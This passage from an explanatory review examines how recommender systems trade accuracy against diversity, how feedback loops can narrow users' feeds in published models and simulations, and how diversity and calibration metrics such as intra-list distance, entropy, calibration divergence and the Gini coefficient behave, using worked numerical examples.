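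With the mixed list, the best film available on an average evening is worth 2.37, compared with 2.05 for ten romances. For the same user and the same films, the mixed list is about 15% better by this measure and about 17% worse by the first. It also has the proportions Steck wanted, which he calls calibrated.

### How much variety the model recommends

The exact match with the user's 70/30 history depends on assuming an exponential distribution. Peng and colleagues prove that other distributions lead to different shares as the list grows. The table gives the best list for the same user under four assumptions about the value of a film in the right genre.

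| Value of a film in the right genre | Best ten films (romance : action) | Romance share in a very long list |
|---|---|---|
| Liked or not, with even odds | 6 : 4 | 50% |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 6 : 4 | 60% |
| Exponential | 7 : 3 | 70% |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto, α = 2) | 9 : 1 | 84% |

If the values of films have an upper limit, a few romances will usually include one close to it, and recommending more adds very little. If the values are heavy-tailed, a few films are worth many times more than the rest. Each extra romance could be one of them, so the gains shrink slowly and romance, as the main interest, still gets most of the recommendations. A service meant to find someone's favourite film of the decade therefore has more reason to concentrate on romance than one that only needs to find a decent film for the evening.

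The 50% figure is surprising, since the user wants romance more than twice as often as action. In this case, each additional film in a genre halves the chance that the user finds nothing to like in it. One extra romance roughly makes up for the difference between 0.7 and 0.3, however long the list is, and one film hardly changes each genre's share of a list of a hundred.

Matching a user's history is therefore not always the best policy. In the published version of *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations*, Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2024) draw an analogy with grocery shops, which give more space to ice cream than to milk even though more customers buy milk. People are fussier about ice cream, so a shop needs more kinds to satisfy them. In one of the paper's simulations, a user wants the first of two types of item 60% of the time. The user likes 70% of the items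 of that type but only 30% of the items of the second. The best ten recommendations contain three items of the first type and seven of the second.

The case for variety is weaker when people use more of the list. If the user either likes a film or doesn't, the best ten-film list has six romances when the user watches one film, but is all romances when the user can watch five. The argument therefore applies better to someone choosing a film for the evening than to someone watching dozens of short videos in a row. Peng and colleagues caution against concluding that heavy users should get one-topic lists, because the model leaves out other reasons for variety, including that people may simply like it.

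The model also assumes that the user can recognise the best film in the list, and that the system has plenty of equally promising films in each genre. If the quality of the remaining films falls quickly, the system runs out of good romances, and even the most accurate list mixes genres. The same effect nearly put an action film in Steck's top ten.

Peng and colleagues tested the idea without separate genres, using vectors learned from reading records on the book site Goodreads. For each of 206 readers, they compared the most accurate list with one that included a close match for each of several past books. They then checked both lists against a book the reader had chosen that wasn't in the system's data. The books in the varied list matched it less closely on average, but the best match in that list was closer. The readers never saw either list, so the test supports the arithmetic with realistic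 tastes but doesn't show which list people would have preferred.

### What variety costs in practice

The loss of accuracy can be small when the adjustment is moderate. When Steck moderately adjusted MovieLens lists towards each user's past genre shares, the average mismatch in the top ten fell by about 60%, while the share of held-back films that appeared in the top ten fell only from 20.9% to 19.9%. A much stronger adjustment reduced that share to 9.0%. Takehi and colleagues reordered lists to protect the worst-served users, which cut failures for those users by up to 33% and, in the best case, lowered average relevance by only 2%.

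These figures come from past records, which may exaggerate the loss of accuracy. A test on such records counts a recommended documentary as a mistake if the user never came across it, even if they would have enjoyed it. *Calibrated Recommendations: Survey and Future Directions* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) reviews 53 papers on matching recommendations to users' past preferences, only one of which reported a live experiment. That experiment showed users more of the less popular items without reducing the click-through rate. It adjusted the popularity of items rather than their topics, so it remains unclear whether recommending more items from users' smaller interests would also avoid reducing clicks.

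Steck's user wants a romance on seven evenings out of ten and an action film on the other three, but can get a list of ten romances on the first day, even from unbiased data and correct probabilities. The objective of predicting as many choices as possible is enough to produce that list. You therefore can't conclude from a one-topic feed alone that the user's tastes have changed or that a feedback loop has been at work. More precise estimates of the user's overall tastes wouldn't fix the list, because the ranking already uses the correct 70% and 30%. Knowing which genre the user wants tonight would help, since the system could then fill the list with action films on the right evenings.

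## How narrowing can build up as the system learns from its own recommendations

Steck's film viewer could get ten romances on the first day, before the system had learned anything from its own recommendations. If the viewer then watches what the system shows, those views become part of the history used to calculate the next scores. This feedback loop can make a small lean towards one topic grow with every round, and can make such a list hard to escape. Researchers mostly study this with equations and simulations, because outsiders rarely get years of a platform's data and nobody can rerun those years without the recommender. The models give different results on whether a person's range shrinks, largely because they make different assumptions about the person.

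### Two topics and one exponent

Suppose 60% of the videos Lena has watched are about baking and 40% are about chess. The system raises each topic's past share to a power g and shows the topics in proportion to the results. If x is the baking share of her history, the baking share of her next round is

x^g / (x^g + (1 − x)^g)

Lena watches everything the system shows her, and the new round then replaces her old history. When g is 2, baking makes up 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of the recommendations.

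| Round | Baking share, g = 0.5 | Baking share, g = 1 | Baking share, g = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 69% |
| 2 | 53% | 60% | 84% |
| 3 | 51% | 60% | 96% |

Each round raises the ratio of baking to chess to the power g. With g = 2, a ratio of 1.5 becomes 2.25 after one round, 5.1 after two and 25.6 after three. Even if baking starts at 51% and chess at 49%, baking's share passes 96% in the seventh round. A calibrated list corresponds to g = 1, and a top-k ranking that gives every place to the larger topic behaves like a very large g.

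The formula doesn't include Lena's tastes, and she never chooses anything for herself. Suppose instead that half of what she watches comes from the feed and half from her own searches, which stay at 60% baking. With g at 2, baking then levels off at 75% of what she watches and 90% of what the system shows her. The loop still narrows her feed a good deal, but her own choices keep it from becoming all baking.

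Replacing the history also speeds up the narrowing. If each round has 100 videos, Lena reaches 96% after 300 views. If the system instead adds each new view to her original 100, she needs about 3,000 new views to reach 96%, because each one changes the overall mix less than the one before.

Chance matters too, particularly when g is 1. A feed of ten videos drawn at random will often have five or seven baking videos instead of six, and the next round starts from that result. Proportional recommendations therefore preserve Lena's balance only on average. The actual share of baking videos drifts from round to round, and if one round happens to contain no chess, the system never recommends chess again.

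Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of collaborative-filtering-based recommendation algorithms on opinion polarization*, analyse a fuller version of this model, with many users and items and a history that accumulates. The chance that a user clicks on an item depends on how often similar users have clicked on it, with those counts raised to a power β. If the system gives so much weight to similarity that each user learns only from their own past, the chance that user u clicks on item i is

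r(u, i)^β / Σ r(u, j)^β

where r(u, i) is the number of times u has already clicked on i and the sum runs over all items j. This is Lena's formula with more than two choices. Bellina and colleagues show that any small departure from equal shares changes at a rate proportional to (β − 1) times its own size. If β is below 1, departures die out and clicks spread evenly over all items. If β is above 1, they grow until each user clicks on a single item.

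The same threshold applies when users learn from each other. Above it, all users end up on one item if the system gives little weight to similarity between users, but groups settle on different items if it gives similarity a lot of weight. The standard formula for recommending what similar users liked sets β to exactly 1, which is the threshold, so a modest change in how a designer weights past clicks could move the system above or below it. However, these simulated users have no tastes, and the winning item is random.

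Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, also assumed that users watch every recommended film, but started from about 94,000 real film ratings on MovieLens. Their simulated users gave each film exactly the rating the system had predicted, and the researchers then retrained the system on those ratings. They measured variety as the average distance between films, based on 1,128 descriptive tags. The average was 6.75 for the users before the simulation and 6.30 for the films recommended in the tenth round, a fall of about 7%.

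Because these users never disagreed with a prediction, their new ratings added no information about their tastes. A real viewer who disliked yet another war film could have corrected the system. Noordeh and colleagues also searched for ratings a single user could give to widen their own recommendations again. None of their methods found any, but such ratings may still exist.

### When watching changes what people want

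A loop can also work through people's interests. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study a user whose interest in an item changes each time the system shows it. They write the interest as a number μ, which is positive if the user likes the item and negative if not. In their simulation, the user clicks with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

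which is 50% at an interest of 0 and 73% at an interest of 1. A click raises μ by a small step δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount, so the average change per showing is δ(2p − 1). With δ at 0.01, that is +0.0046 when μ is 1, +0.009 when μ is 3, and −0.0046 when μ is −1. Once an interest leans one way, repeated showings tend to push it further.

Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it started. It is weakly degenerate if it keeps reaching new extremes but may come back in between, and strongly degenerate if it moves away and never returns. They prove that weak degeneracy requires only that the interest always have some chance of rising when it is above a threshold and some chance of falling when it is below it. An interest that moved up or down on the toss of a coin would qualify but would keep returning to its starting point,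 so weak degeneracy is poor evidence of narrowing. Strong degeneracy requires that the interest move in steps of limited size and that, on average, it rise by at least some minimum amount when it is high enough and fall by at least some minimum amount when it is low enough. In both cases, the system must keep showing the item forever.

Do people meet the stronger condition? The theorems can't settle that, and a simpler version of the model shows how much depends on it:

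μ(t + 1) = (1 + k) μ(t) + b

If k is above 0, interest grows exponentially from almost any starting point. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k. For example, with k at −0.1 and b at 0.1, interest settles at 1, and each showing closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Someone who tires of seeing the same thing is closer to this second case, in which no recommender could drive the interest to an extreme.

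When a user's interests reinforce themselves, the recommender controls how fast they become extreme. Jiang and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 100 items with five recommendations per round. A system that knew the user's interests exactly and always showed the top five drove them to extremes faster than two learning methods that tried out uncertain items, and random recommendations were the slowest. In this model, then, a more accurate recommender narrows faster. Every method except random selection soon concentrated on about five items. The researchers drew δ at random from −0.01 to 0.01 and write that interest diverges for every item, but under their rule this should happen only when δ is positive. When δ is negative, a click lowers interest and pulls a strong liking back towards neutral.

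Exploration, meaning recommending items other than the current best guesses, had mixed effects. Adding a little random noise to the all-knowing system's ranking made interests degenerate faster, because it brought in items by chance whose appeal grew faster than that of the original top five. Larger amounts slowed the degeneration again.

New items can, in principle, prevent it altogether. With a fixed catalogue, a system that runs forever must show at least one item infinitely often. Limiting how often any item appears requires the catalogue to grow in proportion to the number of recommendations. A system that shows five items per round, and each item at most ten times, needs one new item every two rounds. The system must also use the new items, and the all-knowing one kept recommending the same items at every rate of growth tested. An "item" in the model can also stand for a whole category.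 If people are interested in baking in general, rather than in particular videos, a thousand new baking videos would do nothing to protect Lena's interest in chess.

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that Jiang and colleagues treat items as independent, so the system learns nothing about one video from a user's reaction to a similar one. Collaborative filtering depends on such inferences. Their model uses matrix factorisation, which represents the user as a vector u and each item as a vector x. The score s is the dot product of u and x, and the system predicts that the user will like the item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It picks items at random with probability proportional to e^(βs), so when β is high it almost always picks the item with the highest score.

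The user's real chance of liking an item differs from the prediction by

γ × a × 2.33 s e^(−s²)

where γ, between 0 and 1, represents how easily recommendations sway the user, and a is a factor that keeps the result a valid probability. Take a user with γ at 0.5. For an item with a score of 1, the system predicts a 73% chance of a like and the real chance is 85%. For a score of −1, the figures are 27% and 15%. The system corrects its estimate after seeing the response, but then the user's preferences move as well, so the real chance stays ahead of the estimate.

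Kalimeris and colleagues ask whether the two ever settle down. They look for a fixed point, a user vector at which the average update is zero. Under their assumptions the average update works out as

u(t + 1) = (I + Σ c(x) x xᵀ) u(t)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves u unchanged, and every c(x) is a positive number that depends on how often the system shows item x. If the items' features vary in every dimension, the added term makes u longer in each round, so the only fixed point is u = 0, where the system predicts a 50% chance for everything and recommends at random. That point is unstable because even the slightest preference starts to grow. If the features are also uncorrelated, every nonzero score moves further from zero and keeps its sign.

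The result follows from the assumed gap between real and predicted liking. If γ were 0, users would like items as often as the system predicted, so the average update would be zero for every vector and the loop would not amplify anything. The gap also shrinks as preferences get stronger. At a score of 3 it is less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so growth could become extremely slow. Kalimeris and colleagues leave the rate as an open question.

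In their simulations, scores drifted towards clear likes and dislikes, and recommendations concentrated on the items that had matched the user's first vector. They concentrated faster when β was higher. The researchers also simulated a rare type of content, such as problematic videos, making up 0.1% to 1% of the catalogue. For users who leaned towards it at the start, its chance of being recommended next kept rising however rare it was, because ordinary items that resembled it led these users towards it.

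The paper also reports a three-week experiment on Facebook's video recommendations, among users for whom videos with borderline nudity had averaged more than 25% of what they saw over a week. Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for about 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. The treated users saw less of this content, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This is good evidence that the feeds had been showing them more of it than suited them, but it doesn't show whether a feedback loop had produced the high share or whether anyone's tastes had drifted.

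### When tastes stay the same

Users can also end up with distorted feeds while their tastes stay fixed. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 people for whom each item had an essentially constant value. On average, a person could see 98% of that value in advance. In every round, each person chose one new item, the one with the highest

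n^(−0.8) × visible value

where n is the item's place in that person's recommended list. An item in tenth place has to look more than six times as valuable as the item in first place to beat it. The system then reads the choice as a sign of taste, although the position partly caused it. The title's "algorithmic confounding" refers to this mixture of the two causes.

The researchers compared four common approaches, which recommended popular items, items with matching attributes, items a user's friends had chosen, or items selected by matrix factorisation. They added two benchmarks, a random ranking and an ideal one based on each item's true value. To measure homogenisation, they paired each user with the most similar other user and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. They then subtracted the figure for the same pair under ideal recommendations,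 since people with similar tastes ought to choose many of the same items.

When the system trained only once, users became slightly too alike and then drifted back to the ideal level. When it retrained in every one of 90 rounds, all four approaches made users more alike than the ideal rankings did. This extra similarity kept growing, without a matching gain in the value people got from their choices. Users who lost the most value also tended to have become most like their neighbours. Chaney and colleagues suggest that a simple model of tastes may serve people with unusual preferences badly.

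They also conclude that the loop leads people to consume a narrower range of items. The experiment is evidence that retraining causes homogenisation, but their measure can't show whether each person's range narrows. Everyone in the simulation picks exactly one item per round and never repeats one, so each person ends up with the same number of different items under every recommender. Two users could also grow more alike while both explored more genres than before.

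### People who narrow by themselves

Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019) wanted to explain why, in a study of MovieLens logs, people's viewing narrowed over time even without recommendations. Their model, in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, assumes that people don't know what they will like until they try it, and that trying one item also helps them estimate the value of similar items.

Their example has four films in a ring, where film A is next to B and D and opposite C. The viewer expects each film to be worth 0, happens to start with A, and finds that it is worth 0.5. If the values of neighbouring films have a correlation of 0.5, the viewer now expects 0.25 from B and D but only 0.125 from C. The viewer's uncertainty has also fallen more for B and D than for C, so the viewer chooses B or D next.

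Suppose A had been a disappointment, worth −0.5. The viewer would then expect −0.25 from B and D and −0.125 from C. A viewer who cared only about expected value would try C, but one who disliked risk enough might still pick B or D, because they would be less uncertain about those than about C.

Aridor and colleagues then simulated people making 20 choices from a ring of 200 items. Without recommendations, consecutive choices tended to get closer together over time. This narrowing was stronger when an item's value better predicted the value of similar items and when people disliked risk more. Recommendations reduced it, because people learned about good items in parts of the ring they hadn't tried. When people knew the exact value of every item, their consecutive choices grew further apart over time. Recommendations also made people's choices more alike, since everyone received the same information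 about widely liked items.

More variety didn't always make users happier. Among users who didn't mind risk and had no recommendations, those with more varied histories had generally done worse, because users moved to a distant part of the ring after a disappointing item and stayed nearby after a good one. Recommendations improved users' choices on average, but by less when users could already judge an item well from similar ones.

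From the start, the recommender in this model has exact information about how much people in general value each item, and it also has access to each user's beliefs. It doesn't learn from clicks, so the model has no feedback loop through the recommender and can't show what one would do. The model does show that the range of items a person chooses can narrow for reasons that come from the person, and that a recommender with useful information about unfamiliar items can slow this narrowing.

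Better information had a different effect in a simulation by Anwar and colleagues. They placed genres on a line and gave each of 1,000 simulated users a favourite point on it. An item's value to a user was its quality minus the distance between its genre and that point, but users had only rough estimates of genre and quality. Telling them each item's true genre, with or without its true quality, narrowed the range that individuals consumed. Telling them only the true quality widened it.

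Full information therefore narrowed people's choices in Anwar and colleagues' model and widened them in the ring model, seemingly because uncertainty affects users differently in the two. In Anwar and colleagues' model, users know their favourite genre but often stray from it by mistake, so better information helps them stay close to it. In the ring model, users stay close to what they know out of caution, and better information gives them the confidence to leave. Someone choosing a tenth crime novel may know that crime is their favourite genre or may just be cautious, and we can't tell from the models which is more common.

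The recommenders based on past consumption, which left the average individual range about the same, affected mainstream and niche users differently. Most users in the simulation had tastes near the middle of the line, so items there got more views and the system promoted them further. This reduced the range of mainstream users, who were already in the middle, and increased the range of niche users by drawing them towards the blockbusters. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so a platform that tracked only the average would have missed them.

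Anwar and colleagues also found that a recommender can widen each person's range without making people more alike. They tested one that promoted apparently high-quality items from less common genres. It increased both each user's range and the differences between users, mainly because mainstream users, who were in the middle, tried niche items on both sides.

### Does individual diversity rise or fall?

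Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated two years of Amazon shopping and concluded that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. But in the 2026 study of shopping and music, the same team describes such increases as illusory, because individual diversity falls over the months.

Both papers measure individual diversity with a Gini coefficient, where a higher value means less diversity. The coefficient is 0 if a user has consumed each item in their history equally often and approaches 1 if one item among many accounts for nearly all their consumption. In the 2025 simulation, the average coefficient at the end of the two years fell as users relied more on the recommender, by 11% to 35% depending on the system.

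The 2026 study started from six months of real records and simulated 24 monthly rounds, retraining the recommender after each. It tested eight recommenders, including item-to-item collaborative filtering. On each simulated day, users made as many choices as they had in the real data. Each choice came from the recommender's top 20 with a probability called the adoption rate. Otherwise the user chose independently. The researchers tested adoption rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and ran every combination of recommender and adoption rate five times.

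| | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Users and items | 1,021 users, 1,448 items | 366 users, 9,254 artists |
| Individual diversity after 24 months, as adoption rises | Changes little, and with some systems dips at middle rates | Rises with all eight systems |
| Individual diversity month by month, at a fixed adoption rate | Falls at an almost constant pace | Falls quickly, then more slowly |
| Collective diversity after 24 months, as adoption rises | Usually falls | Changes little |
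| Similarity between users, as adoption rises | More than doubles with three systems | Rises by 15% at most |

Barlacchi and colleagues report that individual diversity fell over time in a similar way at every adoption rate, and they conclude that the feedback loop steadily erodes it. But diversity also fell at an adoption rate of zero, where the recommender can't have been the cause.

The rules for independent choices are one possible explanation. A user who ignores the recommender picks from a set of candidates: 40% are items popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own past favourites and 20% are items the user has never tried. The simulation updates this set as users make new choices, and gives popular items more weight for users whose histories are uneven. Past choices therefore influence later ones even without a recommender, much as they do for the cautious film viewers described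 by Aridor and colleagues.

The measure itself offers another explanation, because it uses purchase counts that accumulate over the whole period. Imagine a shopper who buys coffee once a month, along with one product they have never bought before. After the first month, they have bought two products once each, and the Gini coefficient is 0. After n months, they have bought coffee n times and n other products once each, which gives

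(n − 1) / (2(n + 1))

This figure is 0.42 after a year and 0.46 after two. The shopper's habits haven't changed, and they have tried something new every month, yet the measure shows a steady loss of diversity. Starting the measurement after six months of history, as the simulation does, reduces the rise but doesn't remove it, since the figure still goes from 0.36 to 0.47 over the next 24 months. Without a separate calculation for each month's choices, it is hard to say how much of the reported fall in diversity would appear even if habits stayed the same.

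Comparing adoption rates on the same date is a better way to judge the recommender than looking at the trend. Users make the same number of choices at every rate, so any rise that comes from longer histories should affect the runs similarly. They also follow the same rules when they choose for themselves. In this comparison, relying on recommendations made individual consumption clearly more even in the music data and changed it little in the 2026 shopping data. The 2025 paper's answer seems closer to the truth than the later paper allows, at least about evenness.

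Evenness can still mislead a reader who wants to know how many different items people choose. Suppose a shopper makes twenty purchases, ten of coffee and one each of ten other products. The Gini coefficient is 0.41. If a recommender leads the same shopper to buy five products four times each, the coefficient drops to 0, which counts as perfect diversity, while the number of different products falls from eleven to five. Similarly, Barlacchi and colleagues found that users' listening on Last.fm became more even with one of their recommenders, but mostly because users spread their plays differently over artists they already listened to.

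## How to measure narrowing

The two papers by Barlacchi and colleagues reached opposite conclusions partly because they made different comparisons, and such choices can decide whether a study finds narrowing. Suppose a film service wants to know whether its recommendations have narrowed for Nadia, whose viewing history, like that of Steck's user, is 70% romance and 30% action. The service first has to decide what to count.

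### What to count

The service could count the films it shows Nadia or the films she watches. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared recommendations with clicks in six months of logs from a mobile news app. When the system had logged a list of recommendations for the day of a click, the list included the clicked article only 11.29% of the time, compared with 9.13% expected by chance. Readers also reached articles through headlines, category tabs, search and notifications, so the lists are a poor guide to what people read. They are also an imperfect record of what people were shown, because the app logged the lists it generated, not what appeared on screen.

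The next choice is whether to measure the variety of items or of topics. Someone who watches a hundred different baking videos sees many items but only one topic. Topic variety is usually closer to what people mean by narrowing, but it doesn't capture variety of viewpoint, since a feed can cover twelve topics from one political viewpoint. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) separates descriptive measures, which calculate variety of any kind, from normative ones, which test whether a news feed serves democratic aims such as including a range of voices.

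Broad topic labels can hide narrowing. Suppose Nadia's ten recommendations in January are seven romances and three action films, each from a different subgenre. In June, they are seven Christmas romances and three spy films. Both lists are 70% romance and 30% action, but the number of subgenres has fallen from ten to two. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of short videos in which the filter bubble looked stronger as the categories became more detailed. Other groupings can cause the same problem. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) criticises a measure that sorts items into popularity bands, because it misses differences within a band.

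The result also depends on the period measured. If Nadia gets an all-romance list on seven evenings and an all-action list on three, her exposure over the ten evenings is 70% romance and 30% action. A study that measured each list separately would find extreme narrowness, while one that measured the whole period would find none.

Finally, the service may want to give some films more weight than others. Steck suggests using the weights from ranking measures. One common choice gives the film in place r a weight of 1/log₂(r + 1), so the first film counts about three and a half times as much as the tenth. The weighted share of Nadia's three action films is then 20% if they are at the bottom of the list and 47% if they are at the top. *Recommender Systems* (2023) also points to signs that order affects how people perceive a list.

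Measuring consumption by viewing time instead of clicks can reverse the result. If a person watches seven one-minute baking clips and three 21-minute chess lessons, baking accounts for 70% of their clicks, but chess accounts for 90% of their viewing time.

### Measuring one user's range

One approach compares the items in a list with each other. Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005), in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, added up the similarity of every pair of items, so a higher total meant less variety. A longer list has more pairs and therefore tends to get a higher total. Researchers now more often use the average distance between pairs, known as intra-list distance:

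ILD = (sum of d(i, j) over all pairs) / (number of pairs)

Here d(i, j) is the distance between items i and j. Suppose two films have a distance of 0 if they share a genre and 1 if they don't. A list of seven romances and three action films has 45 pairs, of which 21 contain one film of each genre, so its ILD is 21/45, or 0.47.

The average distance between pairs of items in a list depends on how the researcher defines distance, and it doesn't change when the list is reordered. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, found a more serious flaw. A list can have a high average distance while containing many near-duplicates. For example, if films are scored from 0 (lightest) to 1 (bleakest), ten films spaced evenly along the scale have an average distance of 0.41. Five films at 0 and five at 1 have an average of 0.56, although a viewer would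 get only two kinds of film. In tests on MovieLens and Amazon data, choosing items to maximise the average distance often produced such duplicates.

The smallest distance between any two items avoids this problem. It is 0.11 for the evenly spaced films and 0 for the duplicates. But a single pair of duplicates brings it to 0, however varied the rest of the list is. Ohsaka and Togashi consider it more useful for choosing a varied list than for measuring how varied a list is.

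Another approach uses only the share of each topic. If p(g) is the share of topic g, the Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

Entropy is 0 when everything belongs to one topic and is highest when all topics have equal shares, but it is hard to interpret directly. A feed that goes from sixteen equal topics to eight loses half its topics but only a quarter of its entropy. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, recommends converting entropy, H, into an effective number, e^H, which is the number of equally common types that would produce the same entropy. Jost was writing about species, but the arithmetic is the same for topics.

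Nadia's 70/30 history has an entropy of 0.61 and an effective number of 1.84. If romance rose to 90%, the effective number would fall to 1.38, and with only romance it would be 1. The effective number also depends on how finely the labels divide the catalogue. Splitting every topic into two equal halves doubles it, so a figure based on 20 categories can't be compared with one based on 200.

The effective number belongs to a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to rare topics:

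D = (Σ p(g)^q)^(1/(1 − q))

When q is 0, D is the number of topics, and a topic with one video counts as much as a topic with a thousand. As q approaches 1, D approaches e^H. When q is 2, common topics dominate and D is 1/Σ p(g)². Economists call Σ p(g)², a measure of concentration, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI).

These versions can rank the same two lists differently. For example, a list of 25 romances and 25 action films has a D of 2 at every q. A list of 40 romances and two films from each of five other genres has a D of 6 at q = 0, 2.28 at q = 1 and 1.54 at q = 2. The second list is therefore more diverse by entropy, but the first is more diverse by the HHI. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* (Chiu and Chao, 2016) plots D over a range of q for this reason. If two curves cross, any claim about which list is more diverse has to specify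 q.

### Comparing a list with the user's history

None of these measures takes account of what Nadia likes. Steck's calibration divergence compares the genre shares in her history, p(g), with those in her recommendations, q(g):

C = Σ p(g) ln(p(g) / q̃(g)), where q̃(g) = 0.99 q(g) + 0.01 p(g)

The 1% mixture, called smoothing, prevents division by zero when the list leaves out a genre. A perfectly calibrated list has a C of 0. If Nadia gets an all-romance list, as Steck's user did, q̃ is 0.997 for romance and 0.003 for action. The divergence is then

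0.7 ln(0.7/0.997) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.003) = −0.25 + 1.38 = 1.13

Most of that divergence comes from the missing genre, and the value depends heavily on the smoothing. The same list would have a divergence of 1.82 with 0.1% smoothing and 0.46 with 10%. Divergences from papers that use different smoothing can't be compared without recalculating them.

The formula is designed to be sensitive to small interests. Showing a genre 1% of the time to someone who watches it 2% of the time adds about twenty times as much divergence as showing a genre 49% of the time to someone who watches it 50% of the time. According to Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, researchers usually divide a film's weight equally among its genres, so each genre of a four-genre film gets a quarter.

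The table gives the results for five lists that Nadia might receive.

| Ten recommended films | Average distance (ILD) | Entropy | Effective number of genres | Calibration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 romance, 5 action | 0.56 | 0.69 | 2.00 | 0.08 |
| 7 romance, 3 action | 0.47 | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0 |
| 9 romance, 1 action | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| 10 romance | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| 6 romance, 3 action, 1 documentary | 0.60 | 0.90 | 2.45 | 0.11 |

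The last list is the most diverse by every measure of range, but its divergence is almost as high as that of the list with nine romances. Nadia has never watched a documentary, so recommending one takes a place from a genre she already watches. A high divergence therefore shows only that a list differs from her history, not that it is too narrow, and you have to look at the genre shares to see how it differs.

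Calibration can also miss narrowing entirely. Suppose Nadia's history drifts from 70% romance to 90% and then to 100%, and her recommendations match it at each stage. The divergence stays at 0 while the effective number falls from 1.84 to 1. A researcher could detect this by comparing every list with her first few months of viewing. But Corrêa da Silva and Jannach point out that old preferences may no longer be relevant, so a growing gap might just mean that her tastes had changed.

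People may not notice the differences that these formulas measure. In *More of the Same?*, Kasangu, Starke and Trattner gave one group of readers a news feed in which 70% of the articles closely matched their earlier choices, and another group a feed in which 30% did. The groups rated the diversity of their feeds almost identically, at 3.80 and 3.82 out of 5. This is weak evidence that readers can't perceive diversity, because the feeds differed in how closely they matched each reader's past choices, and a feed of unfamiliar articles can still be all about one subject.

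### Measuring all users together

Suppose the service has only twenty films, ten in each genre, and one other user, Theo, whose history is 30% romance and 70% action. The service could give each of them a mix that matches their history, choosing the most popular films in each genre. It could give Nadia all ten romances and Theo all ten action films. Or it could give both of them Nadia's list of seven romances and three action films.

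| | A matching mix for each | One genre each | Nadia's list for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of genres per user | 1.84 | 1.00 | 1.84 |
| Average calibration divergence | 0 | 1.13 | 0.17 |
| Catalogue coverage | 70% | 100% | 50% |
| Gini coefficient across films | 0.44 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Overlap between users (Jaccard) | 0.43 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pooled effective number ÷ individual | 1.09 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

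Catalogue coverage is the number of different items the system recommends to anyone, divided by the number it could recommend. A film shown to one person once counts as much as a film shown to everyone daily. *Diverse personalized recommendations with uncertainty from implicit preference data* (2019) notes that random recommendations achieve very high coverage, and adds a version that counts only items that at least one user clicked. A paper's definition is worth checking, because Ziegler and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of items about which a system can make any prediction.

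The Gini coefficient, which Barlacchi and colleagues applied to single users, can also measure how unequally recommendations fall across the catalogue. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (2023) gives this version as

Gini = Σ (2k − n − 1) p(k) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of items, k is an item's place when they are sorted from least to most recommended, and p(k) is that item's share of all recommendations. As before, 0 means complete equality. Like coverage, this figure can't show whether any one person's list is varied.

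Overlap between users is a measure of homogenisation. Chaney and colleagues used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both lists. With the matching mixes, Nadia and Theo share six of fourteen distinct films, which gives 0.43. *Tag-Aware Recommender Systems* (2012) divides by the length of a list instead, so the same pair would score 0.6. Both versions can be 0 for two people who watch only romances, if they watch different ones.

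Jost's method compares the diversity of topics within individual users' items with the diversity across all users' items. It averages the users' entropies and converts the average into an effective number of topics, then pools everyone's items and converts their entropy in the same way. The pooled number divided by the individual one is 1 if all users have the same mix of topics. If users are weighted equally and have no topics in common, the result is the number of users. Anwar and colleagues make a similar comparison using a ratio of variances, but this requires genres that lie along a line, and real genres such as romance and documentary have no obvious order.

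In the table, the service that gives each person a single genre has the best possible coverage, Gini coefficient and overlap, but the worst individual diversity. A platform that monitored only the three collective measures would judge this service a success.

### How false findings arise

A small sample usually looks narrower than a large one from the same source. Suppose a feed contains a hundred articles, ten on each of ten topics, and a reader clicks ten of them at random. The clicks will cover 6.7 topics on average. The feed's HHI is 0.1 and the expected HHI of the clicks is 0.182, so the clicks look narrower than the feed even though the reader has no preferences.

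Park corrected for this by repeatedly drawing random samples from each user's recommendations, each with as many articles as the user had clicked. Much of the apparent gap in diversity between recommendations and clicks disappeared. An HHI gap of 0.082 remained among the 251 users with enough data, so their clicks really were more concentrated than the recommendations. The imaginary reader's gap happens to be the same size, which shows how easily sample size alone could have produced a gap this large. Park set the minimum amount of data before looking at the results, which protects against picking a convenient group. But the minimum excluded most of the app's 1,583 users, and less active readers may behave differently.

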